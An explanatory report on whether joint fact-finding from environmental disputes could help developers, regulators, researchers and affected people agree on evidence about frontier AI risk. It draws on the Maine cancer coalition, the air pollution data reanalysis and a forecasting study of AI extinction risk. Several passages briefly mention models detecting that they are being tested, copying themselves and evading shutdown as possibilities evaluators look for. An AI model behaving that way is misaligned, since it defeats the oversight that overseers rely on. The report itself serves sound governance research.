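# Joint fact-finding on frontier AI risk: can developers, regulators, researchers and affected people agree on the evidence?

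## What joint fact-finding is and what outsiders lack

Joint fact-finding is a procedure in which the parties to a dispute jointly frame the technical questions, choose the experts and interpret the results. Mediators and planners in the United States developed it for environmental conflicts, where the sides tend to bring their own scientists and end up arguing about whose numbers to believe rather than what to do.

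Disputes over frontier AI models (general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability of their time) are similar in some ways. Developers, regulators, independent researchers and the people who would bear the consequences disagree about how much risk the models pose, partly because developers have most of the evidence and the others see less of it. Nobody seems to have run an exercise on frontier AI under the name of joint fact-finding, but practitioners also use other names for the process. *A User's Guide to Effective Joint Fact Finding* (Adler, 2014) lists nine, from "study groups" to "independent review panels". The name matters less than who can do what in the process, and the environmental literature is fairly specific about that.

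### The method

*A Dialogue, Not a Diatribe* (Karl, Susskind and Wallace, 2007), an article in the journal *Environment*, sets out the method in most detail. Karl was a scientist at the US Geological Survey and Wallace a planning student at MIT. Susskind, an MIT professor and mediator, had founded the Consensus Building Institute, a non-profit that runs processes of this kind. The article describes joint fact-finding as a set of practices for balancing science and politics in environmental decisions. The people affected by a decision help to produce and analyse the information behind it from start to finish, instead of receiving it at the end. A government agency normally convenes the process and, by law, usually keeps the final decision. A facilitator or mediator whom all the parties accept, known as a neutral, runs the conversations.

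The procedure has six steps:

1. Prepare. The convener and a neutral find out who has a stake and what each party wants, and work out what role scientists could usefully play.
2. Scope. The parties draft ground rules, list the technical questions that bear on their interests, and note what existing research answers and where the gaps are. They also take advice on what to do when data conflict.
3. Define the methods. The parties turn general worries into researchable questions. They weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each possible method, and ask whether further study would be worth its cost at all.
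4. Conduct the study. The researchers do the work, check in with the parties as they go, and draw on what non-experts know. Drafts go out for review.
5. Evaluate. The group tests how far the findings depend on particular assumptions, compares them with the published literature, and asks whether they answer the questions the parties started with.
6. Communicate. Scientists and parties present the findings jointly and take questions about how they did the work.

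Half of these steps come before anyone collects data. Karl and colleagues also want the parties to agree, before they review the results, on how they will use them.

A dispute over a flood-control project on the Guadalupe River in San Jose, California, shows how joint fact-finding can work. In 1996 a local conservation district gave notice that it would sue over the project's plan for limiting environmental damage, and two fishing groups joined it. They said they would rather negotiate, and in June 1997 they formed a collaborative with the four public bodies behind the project. The members first agreed on criteria for any acceptable plan, including at least as much flood protection as the current plan offered. Some members were engineers and others knew policy, so they nominated experts to a technical subcommittee. The experts separated what scientists agreed on from what they disputed about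 water temperature and the river's hydraulic capacity, then compared the alternatives on common measures. Within seven months the subcommittee had reported and the group had settled on one alternative. The parties ratified it in July 1998.

Payment from the four public bodies could easily have discredited the facilitators. The members dealt with this through a contract that made the facilitators answerable to the whole collaborative, regardless of who paid them. Anyone designing an AI evaluation that the developer pays for faces the same problem.

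Karl and colleagues set three conditions for a process to be minimally acceptable. The first is representation: all the key groups help to frame the inquiry, and they choose both their own representatives and the researchers. The second is neutral management, with a neutral party selected by the participants. It also requires the scientists to stay involved after submitting their reports to discuss what the findings mean for policy, though they should probably not push a particular outcome. The third is a written agreement in which the convener promises to accept a written statement from the parties and to answer for what it then does, especially if it goes against the group's recommendations. This promise is limited, because the convener keeps the power to decide and gives up only the option of quietly ignoring the result.

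### How it differs from audits, reviews, hearings and rival experts

An auditor compares an organisation's conduct or claims with a standard and reports how well they match. A good audit gives outsiders a reason to believe things they cannot check themselves. But the auditor, the client or the law usually sets the standard beforehand, and the people the organisation might harm need not have a say in what the auditor examines.

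Peer reviewers become involved only once there is a study to criticise. Their criticism can still matter a great deal. Ruell, Burkardt and Clark (2010) give an example in *Resolving Disputes over Science in Natural Resource Agency Decisionmaking*, a review for the US Interior Department. In 1989 a National Academy of Sciences panel overturned the consensus of a federal agency's own scientists on the effects of offshore drilling, and a presidential moratorium on lease sales outside the Gulf of Mexico followed. They also report that separate reviews of the same research can differ considerably. Even when reviewers find a study sound, a sceptical resident may have wanted a different study.

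Affected people can speak during a public comment period. US agencies must take comments on a draft environmental impact statement and address each one. Critics complain that the agencies have often made up their minds by then, and Karl and colleagues call this style of consultation "inform, invite, and ignore". The agencies reply that the comments are generally poor and unsupported. Both complaints could be true for the same reason if commenters see a finished document but little of the evidence and choices behind it.

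When rival parties hire their own experts, every party that can afford one has a scientist it trusts. Ruell and colleagues explain that these scientists often study different parts of the problem, so onlookers think there is equal evidence on both sides even though the findings may not contradict each other. Some reformers proposed a "science court", in which a panel of experts would hear opposing scientists and rule on the facts. Critics objected that this would only encourage each side to withhold information that did not help it. The professional forum is more similar to joint fact-finding. Scientists associated with each side work with more neutral ones until they reach a consensus, whereas joint fact-finding includes everyone else as well as the scientists.

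These differences are partly a matter of degree. The Consensus Building Institute's *Joint Fact Finding in a Land Use Context* (2007), a set of conference slides, ranks the options by how much trust and legitimacy they should produce. Conventional research, which a team carries out and then presents to the public, ranks lowest, and research that citizens and experts conduct together ranks highest. Using an independent fact-finder whom the stakeholders have agreed on ranks between them.

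### What the method can settle

*Joint Fact-Finding*, a short account from the MIT Science Impact Collaborative, claims only that working from the same results can help people build a common understanding of their situation. Proponents do not promise agreement on what to do. The parties will still hold different values and may still read the data differently.

Ruell and colleagues explain this modesty. Settling a measurement should end a conflict that is only about which measurement is right, but a conflict over who gains and who loses will probably outlast any finding. If a developer and its critics agreed that a model had completed a dangerous task in three out of ten trials, they could still disagree about releasing it, because that depends on how much they value the model's benefits and on who would suffer the harm. But they would no longer be arguing about the test result, and everyone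 else could see more clearly what they disagreed about. A joint study of cancer rates in four Maine towns ended with a range of interpretations and no verdict. For whatever stays uncertain, the Consensus Building Institute recommends contingent agreements, in which the parties act on what they know, monitor the results together and revise the plan as they learn.

There is little evidence that joint fact-finding works. Karl and colleagues picked their three cases as successes and concede that others might not count as successes. Susskind's own institute supplied the facilitators for one of the three. Ruell and colleagues found very little empirical testing of any approach to disputes over science, and judgements of whether collaborative approaches succeeded rested largely on what participants thought of the process. They also describe how joint fact-finding can fail when someone who benefits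 from the status quo rejects the results and asks for more research, which any powerful party could do.

### What a frontier developer knows

Karl and colleagues assume that a well-run process makes all forms of knowledge accessible to all stakeholders. This was at least roughly feasible on the Guadalupe River, which more than one party could measure. But a proprietary frontier model is stored on computers that its developer controls, as is most of what anyone would need to judge it. This is an information asymmetry, in which one party knows relevant facts that the others cannot observe.

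Some of those facts concern the models. Developers train and test models before announcing them, so they may know about systems that outsiders have never heard of. They hold the training data, which could show whether a model was trained on a test's questions. They also hold checkpoints, copies of the model saved at intervals during training, which could show when a worrying behaviour first appeared. And they can read the raw reasoning traces, the working that many models write out before they answer, while users may get only a summary or nothing.

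Outsiders also lack facts about the company itself. Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own models within the company. It can involve models that the public cannot yet use, working on code and systems that the public cannot see. The company's incident logs record what went wrong during internal deployment, and perhaps what nearly went wrong.

This causes trouble for joint fact-finding before any study begins, because a party can only propose a question if it knows there is something to ask about. The fishing groups in San Jose knew that water temperature mattered, but nobody outside a developer can ask how an unannounced model behaved in a test they do not know about. Ruell and colleagues also cite mediation scholars who warn that agreements unravel when weaker parties later discover that others used their power to withhold expertise.

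Developers lack some of the evidence too. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that users and external researchers often see behaviour that may never emerge in controlled tests. What they see resembles the local knowledge that environmental mediators try to bring in, and it gives developers some reason of their own to want others to take part.

### Queries, internals, documents and staff

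An outside evaluator's access determines how much of the gap they can close. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on third-party assessment of leading AI companies, uses the term "black-box access" for cases where the evaluator sends the model inputs and analyses the outputs. This can answer a question such as "Will the model explain how to break into a company's network if the user keeps pressing?" A no is weaker evidence than a yes, because a more skilled questioner might have got a different answer.

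White-box access adds the model's architecture, its weights (the numbers adjusted in training) and its activations (the values it computes while it runs). Gray-box access lies in between. With access to the model's internals, a researcher can investigate whether a model that behaves well in a test has detected that it is being tested, which its answers alone may not reveal.

An evaluator with complete access to the model still cannot see inside the company. That requires what *Frontier AI Auditing* calls outside-the-box access, to things like source code, training data and internal evaluation results. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) adds written procedures, interviews, walkthroughs and incident records. For example, someone with a full copy of the weights but without this access could not answer the question "When a monitor last flagged a model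 in internal use, who read the alert, and what did they do?"

*Frontier AI Auditing* reports that, as of January 2026, outsiders had obtained rather little of this. Its list consists of testing through the interface that customers' software uses, limited non-public documentation, reasoning traces, versions of models that developers had trained to help without refusing, private company attestations (formal statements that a particular claim is true), and one staff interview. In practice, developers decided what access to give. Limited access restricts what an evaluator can honestly conclude. Auditors distinguish reasonable assurance from limited assurance, and below a minimum level of access they can offer only limited assurance.

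Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* acknowledges that wider access to model weights or training pipelines creates risks, including catastrophic misuse and threats to national security. Developers also have a competitive motive, and outsiders often cannot tell which motive explains a refusal. An economic theory of selective disclosure addresses what outsiders may reasonably infer from silence. Full access for everyone is therefore not a serious standard for frontier AI, and any joint process has to work with partial access.

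### Five questions

The organisers of AI evaluations, consultations and accident inquiries describe their work in very different terms. Five questions make these exercises comparable with each other and with joint fact-finding.

1. Who chose the questions? Under the full method, all the key groups did. An evaluator who takes the questions from the developer may do rigorous work and still miss what a regulator or an injured party needed to know.
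2. When did outsiders come in? Someone who arrives before the study can change its design. Someone who arrives after the decision can only criticise it.
3. Who saw the evidence? It makes a large difference whether a party examined the raw material, read a report on it, or heard from the developer that it was in order.
4. Who could change or withhold the findings? Redaction, the removal of information from a report before publication, is the obvious case. A developer that pays the evaluators or can end their access also has a hold over them, even if it never edits a word.
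5. What did the parties accept afterwards? A published report is no proof that anyone accepted it, and a party can accept a finding while rejecting the conclusion that others draw from it. Acceptance may not lead to action either: Ruell and colleagues note that many environmental agreements satisfied every party involved and then, for political reasons, never took effect.

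## Two earlier disputes: a cancer study in Maine and the air pollution data

The Guadalupe River case went about as well as joint fact-finding can go. Two other disputes from the 1990s were harder. In Maine, a coalition of residents, agencies and businesses studied local cancer rates but could not agree on what the results meant. A few years later the Health Effects Institute, a research body in Massachusetts, arranged for outsiders to re-examine two studies of air pollution, using data that the original researchers had promised to keep confidential. The Maine coalition followed the joint fact-finding method closely and the institute followed only parts of it, but the air pollution dispute was more like the one over frontier AI because one side held evidence that the other could not see.

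### The mill towns

In the early 1990s, a paper mill employed about 35% of the workforce in four towns in Maine's Androscoggin River valley (Rumford, Mexico, Peru and Dixfield), which had about 15,000 people in total. Some residents had suspected for years that the mill was making them ill. According to *Her Town Depended on the Mill*, a book review reposted by the environmental health group CHEJ, a local doctor read a study in 1981 that reported prostate and colon cancer rates in his community at nearly twice the national average. He took it to the hospital's board, which ignored it. A few years later a state survey suggested that Rumford had especially high rates of cancer and lung disease, but the state epidemiologist insisted that the data were inconclusive. Then a Boston television programme called the area "Cancer Valley". Karl and colleagues write that some people blamed the mill for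 the deaths of relatives, while others feared that criticism would destroy the local economy.

In 1994 Maine's Department of Environmental Protection, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and local residents set up the Northern Oxford County Coalition. Residents already considered the state department responsible for air quality, so they accepted it as convener. The EPA funded the process with a grant. Karl and colleagues consider this money critical because the mill's owners could have paid, but the other participants would not have seen them as neutral. Because the parties already saw the EPA as an unbiased funder, the coalition didn't need a contract like the one that protected the Guadalupe facilitators' independence.

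The first meetings were confrontational and unproductive, so the EPA brought in facilitators from the Consensus Building Institute. They assessed the conflict and invited eight groups: state and federal agencies, local government, small and large businesses, organised labour, interested citizens, health care providers, environmental advocacy groups, and state-level non-profits concerned with public health and the environment. The members signed ground rules with little discussion because they wanted to get to the substance. After a year of meetings, they rewrote the rules to add a time-out for people who dominated the conversation and a list where they could record disagreements and move on.

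A subcommittee took on the question of cancer rates, although few members had ever worked on a scientific study. It had trouble choosing an expert because some candidates had not fully disclosed information relevant to their neutrality, and members objected to particular people. Eventually it agreed on an epidemiologist. Karl and colleagues think the coalition accepted his findings more readily because it had taken those objections seriously.

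The members then found that they wanted different studies. Some wanted to know whether cancer rates in the four towns differed from rates elsewhere in Maine, while others wanted to know what was causing the cancers. To answer the first question, epidemiologists count new cases over a period (the incidence) and compare them with the number expected in a similar population. To find a cause, they also have to establish who was exposed to what and rule out other explanations, such as smoking. The coalition chose to study incidence, although even a clear result would not have shown whether the mill was to blame. One member, who had experience in epidemiology and represented groups that wanted to study causes, was important in getting the others to agree. Karl and colleagues conclude that a partisan expert can sometimes be as useful as a neutral one.

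The epidemiologist's study did not give a clear result. The members disagreed about what to conclude from it and asked peer reviewers for advice, but the reviewers disagreed too. The towns' small size was probably part of the difficulty. Fifteen thousand people have few cases of any one cancer in a year, so it is hard to tell a real excess from chance. The facilitators urged the group to describe a range of interpretations, and it did. Nine of the ten members of the technical subcommittee backed its report, and the tenth submitted a letter explaining his concerns. The coalition sent its own final report, as a newsletter, to every household in the four towns.

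The coalition never established whether there was a cancer cluster or whether the mill had caused one, but it did lead to efforts to reduce smoking, free annual health screening, and subsidies for homeowners to detect and reduce radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and can cause lung cancer. Some members used the leftover money to form a new coalition on local public health. These measures made sense whether or not the mill had caused cancer, which is presumably why people who disagreed about the mill could support them. A less generous explanation is also possible, since none of the measures that Karl and colleagues list required the mill to do anything.

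Some residents did not consider the matter closed. The Architectural League's *River Valley, Maine* describes a later project in which local people compiled a "cancer yearbook" of faces and stories. Its editors believe that the illness is connected to the industry and that people have ignored the facts in the past.

The Guadalupe River collaborative had its technical subcommittee's report within seven months, while the Maine coalition had not settled its ground rules in that time. According to CONCUR's *Scott McCreary CV* (2016), from the firm whose president mediated the agreement, the collaborative broke a 40-year impasse over flood control. It had several advantages. The parties had already agreed on the criteria for a good plan, so the experts only had to compare the alternatives, and the threat of a lawsuit gave the public bodies a reason to settle. A team would also monitor the river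 and could adjust the plan if a forecast turned out to be wrong. The people in Maine were asking whether something had already killed their neighbours. They had no shared plan to choose and no way to correct a wrong answer later. This suggests that joint fact-finding is easier when the parties already have to make a decision together and need information to make it.

### The air pollution data

In 1993 researchers at Harvard and elsewhere published the Six Cities Study, which followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. It found that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one, after adjusting for smoking and other differences. In 1995 another team reported a similar difference, 17%, among 552,138 people whom the American Cancer Society had enrolled for other research. Both teams linked the higher death rates to fine particles, which are less than 2.5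 micrometres across.

The studies became contentious in 1997, when the EPA used them to support a new national standard for fine particles. Critics suspected that the researchers had not properly accounted for factors such as passive smoking and lack of exercise, or that a few years of pollution measurements could not represent decades of exposure. Some people insisted that the public should have access to any federally funded data. Others replied that the researchers had promised their subjects confidentiality and had rights over their own work.

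Industry representatives, members of Congress and other scientists pressed the EPA, which then pressed Harvard and the Cancer Society. In April 1997 a Harvard dean wrote to the Health Effects Institute, asking it to organise a reanalysis and offering access to the data. The Cancer Society later made a similar request. In a grant record from some years later, the EPA describes the project as requested by the agency, Congress and industry. That is a fair account of where the pressure came from, but Harvard and the Cancer Society held the data and still had to agree.

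The institute's funding was one reason to choose it. According to the Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000), the main report on the project, the institute typically receives half its funds from the EPA and half from 28 companies that make or sell motor vehicles and engines. Because the regulator and a regulated industry paid equal shares, neither could easily accuse the other of buying the result. The balance was incomplete, because other industries also had a lot to lose. The Six Cities findings proved costly for the operators of power plants that burn fossil fuels, according to Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates*.

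The institute appointed a nine-member Expert Panel to oversee the work. The institute excluded anyone connected to either study, but it did not automatically reject people who had taken a public position on the new standard. Two members, Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, had published criticisms of the evidence. Frederick Lipfert, who had also published criticisms, joined a separate Advisory Board alongside employees of the EPA, Mobil, General Motors, the United Auto Workers and the American Lung Association.

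Outsiders took part before anyone had chosen the analysts. In June 1997, 75 people, including the original researchers and some of their critics, attended a workshop to identify hypotheses that a reanalysis could test. Thirteen teams then applied to do the work, and the Expert Panel recommended a Canadian group under Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The panel treated both close collaboration with the original researchers and authorship of the EPA's own review of the evidence as conflicts of interest. Krewski's team and the panel wrote the plan of analysis together, took comments from the Advisory Board and the original researchers, and presented it for public comment.

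This falls short of joint fact-finding because the interested parties advised on the questions but did not choose the researchers. The institute also wanted the Advisory Board's comments mainly at the planning stage, so the parties never interpreted the results together. Residents of the polluted cities had no seat of their own, although the union and the Lung Association may have spoken for some of them.

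In March 1998 the institute, the Expert Panel, Krewski's team and the original researchers signed a memorandum on who could see the data. Krewski's team got access to the original data, including personal health information, but had to keep it in a secure computing facility. The original researchers still owned the data, and nobody on the team could knowingly pass it on without their written consent. At the end, the team had to return or dispose of its copies. In return, the team could publish all its methods and results. The institute could show the data to its own reviewers under confidentiality agreements. The original researchers answered questions throughout, but they took no part in the reanalysis and could not edit it. The memorandum gave them the right to comment on the results, and the institute printed their comments at the back of the report. The institute's sponsors did not review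 the report before publication.

Independent auditors first checked random samples of 250 questionnaires and 250 death certificates from each study. At Harvard they found a programming error that had dropped about 1% of the follow-up time, along with a few smaller mistakes. They could trace most of the health records, but the original database of pollution measurements no longer existed. The Cancer Society had destroyed its paper questionnaires and death certificates after microfilming them, and had lost other documents in a move from New York to Atlanta. It had no raw pollution data, so Krewski's team built a new set from historical records, which gave essentially the same results.

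When the team repeated the original calculations, it found a difference in death rates of 28% for the Six Cities Study (originally 26%) and 18% for the Cancer Society study (originally 17%). It then tried many other models, some of which changed the results more. Neighbouring cities tend to have similar pollution and similar death rates, so the half a million people in 154 cities were not independent observations. The original researchers had not allowed for this. The team estimated that such regional patterns might account for 24% to 64% of the apparent effect of sulfate, one component of the pollution. When it added sulfur dioxide to the models, the association with sulfate remained statistically significant in only one of them.

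Overall, the link between air pollution and mortality held up, though industry's critics had been right that the original models left something out. The team concluded that more than one pollutant might be responsible, and the institute's reviewers added that no single study of this kind can establish a cause. The project took about two years and cost $899,046, which seems cheap for evidence behind a national standard.

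It did not end the dispute. Thirteen years later Lamar Smith, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, subpoenaed the EPA for the Six Cities data. Physics Today, in *Congressional committee subpoenas EPA for pollution study data* (2013), reported that he planned to give the data to "independent" scientists and had repeatedly asked for the Cancer Society's as well. The committee claimed on its web page *Committee Investigation into EPA's Secret Science* that only a select few who supported the EPA's agenda could analyse the data. In a letter, *Ranking Member Johnson Expresses Serious Concerns over EPA Subpoena*, the committee's Democrats quoted Smith's two examples of scientists who could not, Stan Young, a statistician, and Jim Enstrom, an epidemiologist at the University of California, Los Angeles.

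The Democrats answered in *Committee Republicans Continue Partisan Vendetta Against EPA* that the data were confidential but not secret, and that scores of research teams had used them. They said the EPA had even given the committee a version of the Six Cities data without names. So the two sides disagreed about who had access to the data as well as about air pollution. The Harvard Crimson reported that two of the original researchers still refused to disclose the data, citing their subjects' privacy and similar findings from other studies.

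Smith's complaint seems to fit what happened after the reanalysis better than the reanalysis itself, which critics had helped to oversee. Krewski's team had to give up its copies of the data, so a sceptic who had not taken part in 1998 had to either trust the people who had or ask permission from the researchers he wanted to criticise. Later evidence has mostly supported the original findings. In 2022 the Health Effects Institute published a study of 68.5 million older Americans that found a higher risk of death even where pollution was below the national standard (RNRF, *New U.S. Study Reports Health Effects at Air Pollution Levels Below Current*, 2022). This is much stronger evidence than another look at 8,111 people could provide. However, a Harvard professor led part of the work and the same institute published it, so it may not have persuaded anyone who objected to the institutions.

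### How often it works

Nobody seems to have measured how often joint fact-finding succeeds. The closest research is on environmental conflict resolution, a broader category covering any process in which a third party helps people deliberate over an environmental issue. Emerson, Orr and colleagues (2009), in *Environmental Conflict Resolution*, report that earlier researchers had found agreement rates between 61% and 93%, depending on who was reporting and when they collected the data. That range is too wide to be much use as a success rate, and we can learn little from it about joint fact-finding in particular, or about whether the parties agreed on something true.

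Emerson and colleagues studied 52 cases that finished between 2005 and 2007. They found that the parties did better, both in reaching agreement and in their working relationships, when participants engaged effectively with each other. It also helped to have the right parties present, a skilled mediator, and relevant, high-quality information. The measure of information included whether everyone accepted it as valid and had access to it, so the finding is at least consistent with the theory behind joint fact-finding.

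The study has serious limits. Most of the measures came from surveys of the participants after the process had ended, including their recollections of how well they had worked together before it began. The study did not compare these cases with similar disputes handled in other ways. Participants and mediators gave fairly similar answers about how much agreement they had reached (a correlation of 0.67), but their views of the agreement's quality were only weakly correlated (between 0.19 and 0.26). The study also came out of a partnership of government programmes that sponsor this kind of work and wanted to evaluate it.

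Practitioners wrote most of the rest. All three of the successful cases in Karl and colleagues' article come from sources close to the people who ran them or who promote the method:

- The Guadalupe account draws on Peyser, in *How does participation in the framing, review, and incorporation of scientific information*, a master's thesis that Susskind supervised.
- The Maine account draws on a chapter that Patrick Field, the managing director of the Consensus Building Institute, co-wrote for a handbook that Susskind co-edited.
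- The remaining case, a 1998 panel on farm water use in California, draws on Gamman, McCreary and Brooks (2001), in *Refining and testing joint fact-finding for environmental dispute resolution*. They were mediators at CONCUR, which had facilitated the panel, and they gave their article the subtitle "Ten years of success".

Insiders are often the only people who know what happened in these processes, so their accounts are useful. But a mediator who publishes his failures may find it harder to get work, so cases that go badly are probably less likely to be published.

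The World Bank Group's Compliance Advisor Ombudsman, which handles complaints about private-sector projects that the group supports, gives a little more detail in its own guide to joint fact-finding. The guide describes a dispute over noise from a company's operations. The parties first let one side choose the expert because this seemed easier, but neither side was satisfied with his objectivity or the quality of his work. They then chose a team jointly and eventually reached an agreement. The company paid for the team on condition that the experts stayed independent. The case is useful evidence that joint selection matters, but outsiders cannot check it because the process was confidential and the guide names neither the company nor the country.

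Academic work supports a modest version of the practitioners' claims. Schenk (2019), in *Building shared understanding and advancing shared governance through multi-stakeholder joint fact finding*, compared cases on renewable energy, desalination and climate adaptation. He concluded that the method can reduce fighting over data but, as its proponents concede, cannot determine what the parties should do. The Maine coalition did not achieve even that reduction, since its members still disagreed about what the data meant.

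### What depended on the data holder

For the reanalysis, the institute chose the panel, the panel chose the analysts, and the analysts could publish results that the original researchers disliked. But the reanalysis could not have happened if Harvard and the Cancer Society, which held the data, had refused access. The auditors also relied on them for explanations and records. Several of the Six Cities researchers still worked at Harvard and could answer questions about their methods, but only one epidemiologist who had worked on the Cancer Society study was available. The Cancer Society had lost documents that it could not replace, even with the will to help. After the reanalysis, Harvard and the Cancer Society still decided who could see the data.

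The Maine coalition needed less from the mill, because an epidemiologist can count cancer cases from health records, which a paper company does not control. To study causes, the epidemiologist would have needed to know what the mill had released over the years and which workers it had exposed, and the mill was probably the only source for some of that. The coalition chose to study incidence rather than causes to settle a disagreement among its members, but incidence may also have been the only one of the two questions it could answer without the mill's help.

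Where the data holder's cooperation did matter, the holder tended to cooperate under pressure. The EPA, Congress and industry were all pressing Harvard before its dean offered the data. A company faced similar pressure in the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman's best-documented case, which ran in Mongolia from 2013 to 2017. Nomadic herders believed that the Oyu Tolgoi copper and gold mine was damaging their water and pasture. The herders, the local government and the company jointly chose experts to study the mine's effects and whether the company had paid adequate compensation. They signed final agreements in May 2017. Taking part was voluntary, but if any party leaves such a process, the ombudsman's office transfers the complaint to its compliance arm, so a company cannot assume that refusing to cooperate will end the complaint.

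The 1998 memorandum also made it easier for the data holders to cooperate. Krewski's team could see the personal records it needed, while the public saw only methods and results. A frontier developer could similarly let a few evaluators see almost everything under confidentiality, instead of letting everyone see very little. This would be harder to rely on, though, because developers replace their models within months, and outsiders whose access ended with the report would soon know little about the models in use. A single reanalysis of the air pollution data stayed relevant for years because the records of people who enrolled in the 1970s and 1980s do not change much.

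## When people who disagree about AI risk study it together

The Maine coalition and the air pollution researchers could count deaths and illnesses. Much of the argument about frontier AI is about a catastrophe that has not happened, and people on both sides have read many of the same papers. If they still disagree after studying the question together, the developers' private knowledge can't fully explain the disagreement.

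In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, brought together people who disagreed about AI risk to study it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, a method in which opponents show that they can describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. This resembles the early steps of joint fact-finding, when the parties choose the questions. However, the participants relied on reading and discussion and collected no new data about AI models.

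### Eight weeks of argument

The institute had already run a forecasting tournament in 2022 with AI experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had barely encountered the arguments for AI risk, or that the experts weren't the right people to make them.

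For the follow-up, the institute recruited fewer people and asked each of them to do more work. It chose 11 sceptics from the tournament who had put the chance of extinction below 1% and explained their reasoning well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. It also chose 11 "concerned" participants, whom it expected to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, suggested some of the concerned participants, and the institute then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI.

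The participants argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which the pair tried to summarise each other's views and work out what would change them. The sceptics read Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays and other material on AI risk, and most of them attended question sessions with experts from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

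Participants forecast whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. At the start, the median forecast was 0.10% among sceptics and 25% among concerned participants. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. The gap between them had narrowed by about a fifth, and nearly all of the change came from the concerned group.

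The discussions probably had less effect than that. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. At the end, the median concerned participant still thought a catastrophe was more than 160 times as likely as the median sceptic did.

Scientists in other fields have had somewhat more success. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked researchers who had taken part in such projects whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated". The researchers rarely abandoned their original theories but often came away with a more nuanced view of the problem. However, most of them had run experiments together, and the AI forecasters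 could not test predictions about 2100 that way.

### What would change a forecast

The participants' main task was to look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's forecast. They and the institute's staff came up with about 250 ideas, and the staff turned the most promising into forecasting questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four others. All but one of the questions would have an answer by around 2030.

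For each question, a participant estimated the chance that the answer would be yes, and the chance of catastrophe if it was. The staff could then infer the participant's forecast if the answer was no, because the two forecasts, weighted by how likely each answer is, must average to the participant's current forecast.

Rosenberg and colleagues call the expected size of the change a question's value of information. They calculate it like this:

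value of information = P(yes) × D(yes) + P(no) × D(no)

D measures how far the answer would move the forecast. If the current forecast is q and the new one is p, then D = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)). They used logarithms because a move from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than a move from 15% to 18%. A shocking event can have a low value of information if the forecaster thinks it almost certainly won't happen.

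In one example, a forecaster called Alice gives a 20% chance of catastrophe. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, her forecast rises to 28%, and if it doesn't, her forecast falls to 15.7%. The value of information for this question is about 0.0045, roughly 2% of the maximum, which is the value of knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. That made it a relatively good crux by the project's standards. Even when each participant picked their own best question, the median was only 5% of the maximum for the concerned group and 10% for the sceptics.

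Some popular topics were poor cruxes. The median participant in each group would not change their forecast if the US economy grew by 4% a year until 2030, or if the government required developers to test models before deployment. The median sceptic's forecast would rise only from 0.10% to 0.12% if an AI solved one of the great open problems in mathematics.

### The evaluator's finding

A second measure, the value of discrimination, is how much closer two people's views would be, on average, once both knew the answer to a question. The best question on this measure was whether a third-party evaluator, METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar project, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan their own replication, acquire resources, and evade deactivation "in the wild". It was the most useful question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

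Rosenberg and colleagues work through the numbers for the pair in the middle of the ranking, under the aliases Blake and Yael:

| | Chance of a yes | Current forecast of catastrophe | Forecast after a yes | Forecast after a no |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blake (sceptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

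They combine the two estimated probabilities of a yes into one, 22.17%, by taking the geometric mean of the odds. The expected gap is then 0.2217 × 30.3 + 0.7783 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, so the best crux in the study would be expected to narrow the 22.7-point gap by about one point. Their logarithmic measure gives a reduction of 5.35%, which they present as a fall to 21.48 points.

Surprisingly, Blake and Yael would end up further apart if METR found these capabilities, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake would hardly react. They would move closer only if METR did not find them, which would reassure Yael. But that result should not reassure Yael much if METR had tested only the models that developers chose to show it.

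Answering the same question would affect other pairs differently. It would remove 23% of the disagreement between two participants called Flint and Riley. Some concerned participants would be less worried if the answer were yes, because it would mean that evaluators were good enough to catch dangerous capabilities in time.

### Why they still disagreed

Misunderstanding seems unlikely to be the main reason the participants disagreed, because in a survey at the end each group listed roughly the same arguments for the other side as the other side gave for itself. But a few participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them, and people can list an argument without seeing why someone finds it convincing.

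The concerned participants and the sceptics expected different things to happen in the next few years, but this does not seem to explain most of their disagreement about catastrophe. The median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that an evaluator would find the dangerous capabilities, and the median sceptic gave 1%. If that difference were the source of the disagreement, the two groups' forecasts of catastrophe should be close once both assume the same finding. Assuming the evaluator would find the capabilities, the median concerned participant forecast a 25% chance of catastrophe and the median sceptic forecast 1%. Assuming it would not, they forecast about 23% and 0.1%. The institute did not ask for forecasts that assumed the same kind of result on several questions, so a run of alarming results could have a larger effect than any one of them.

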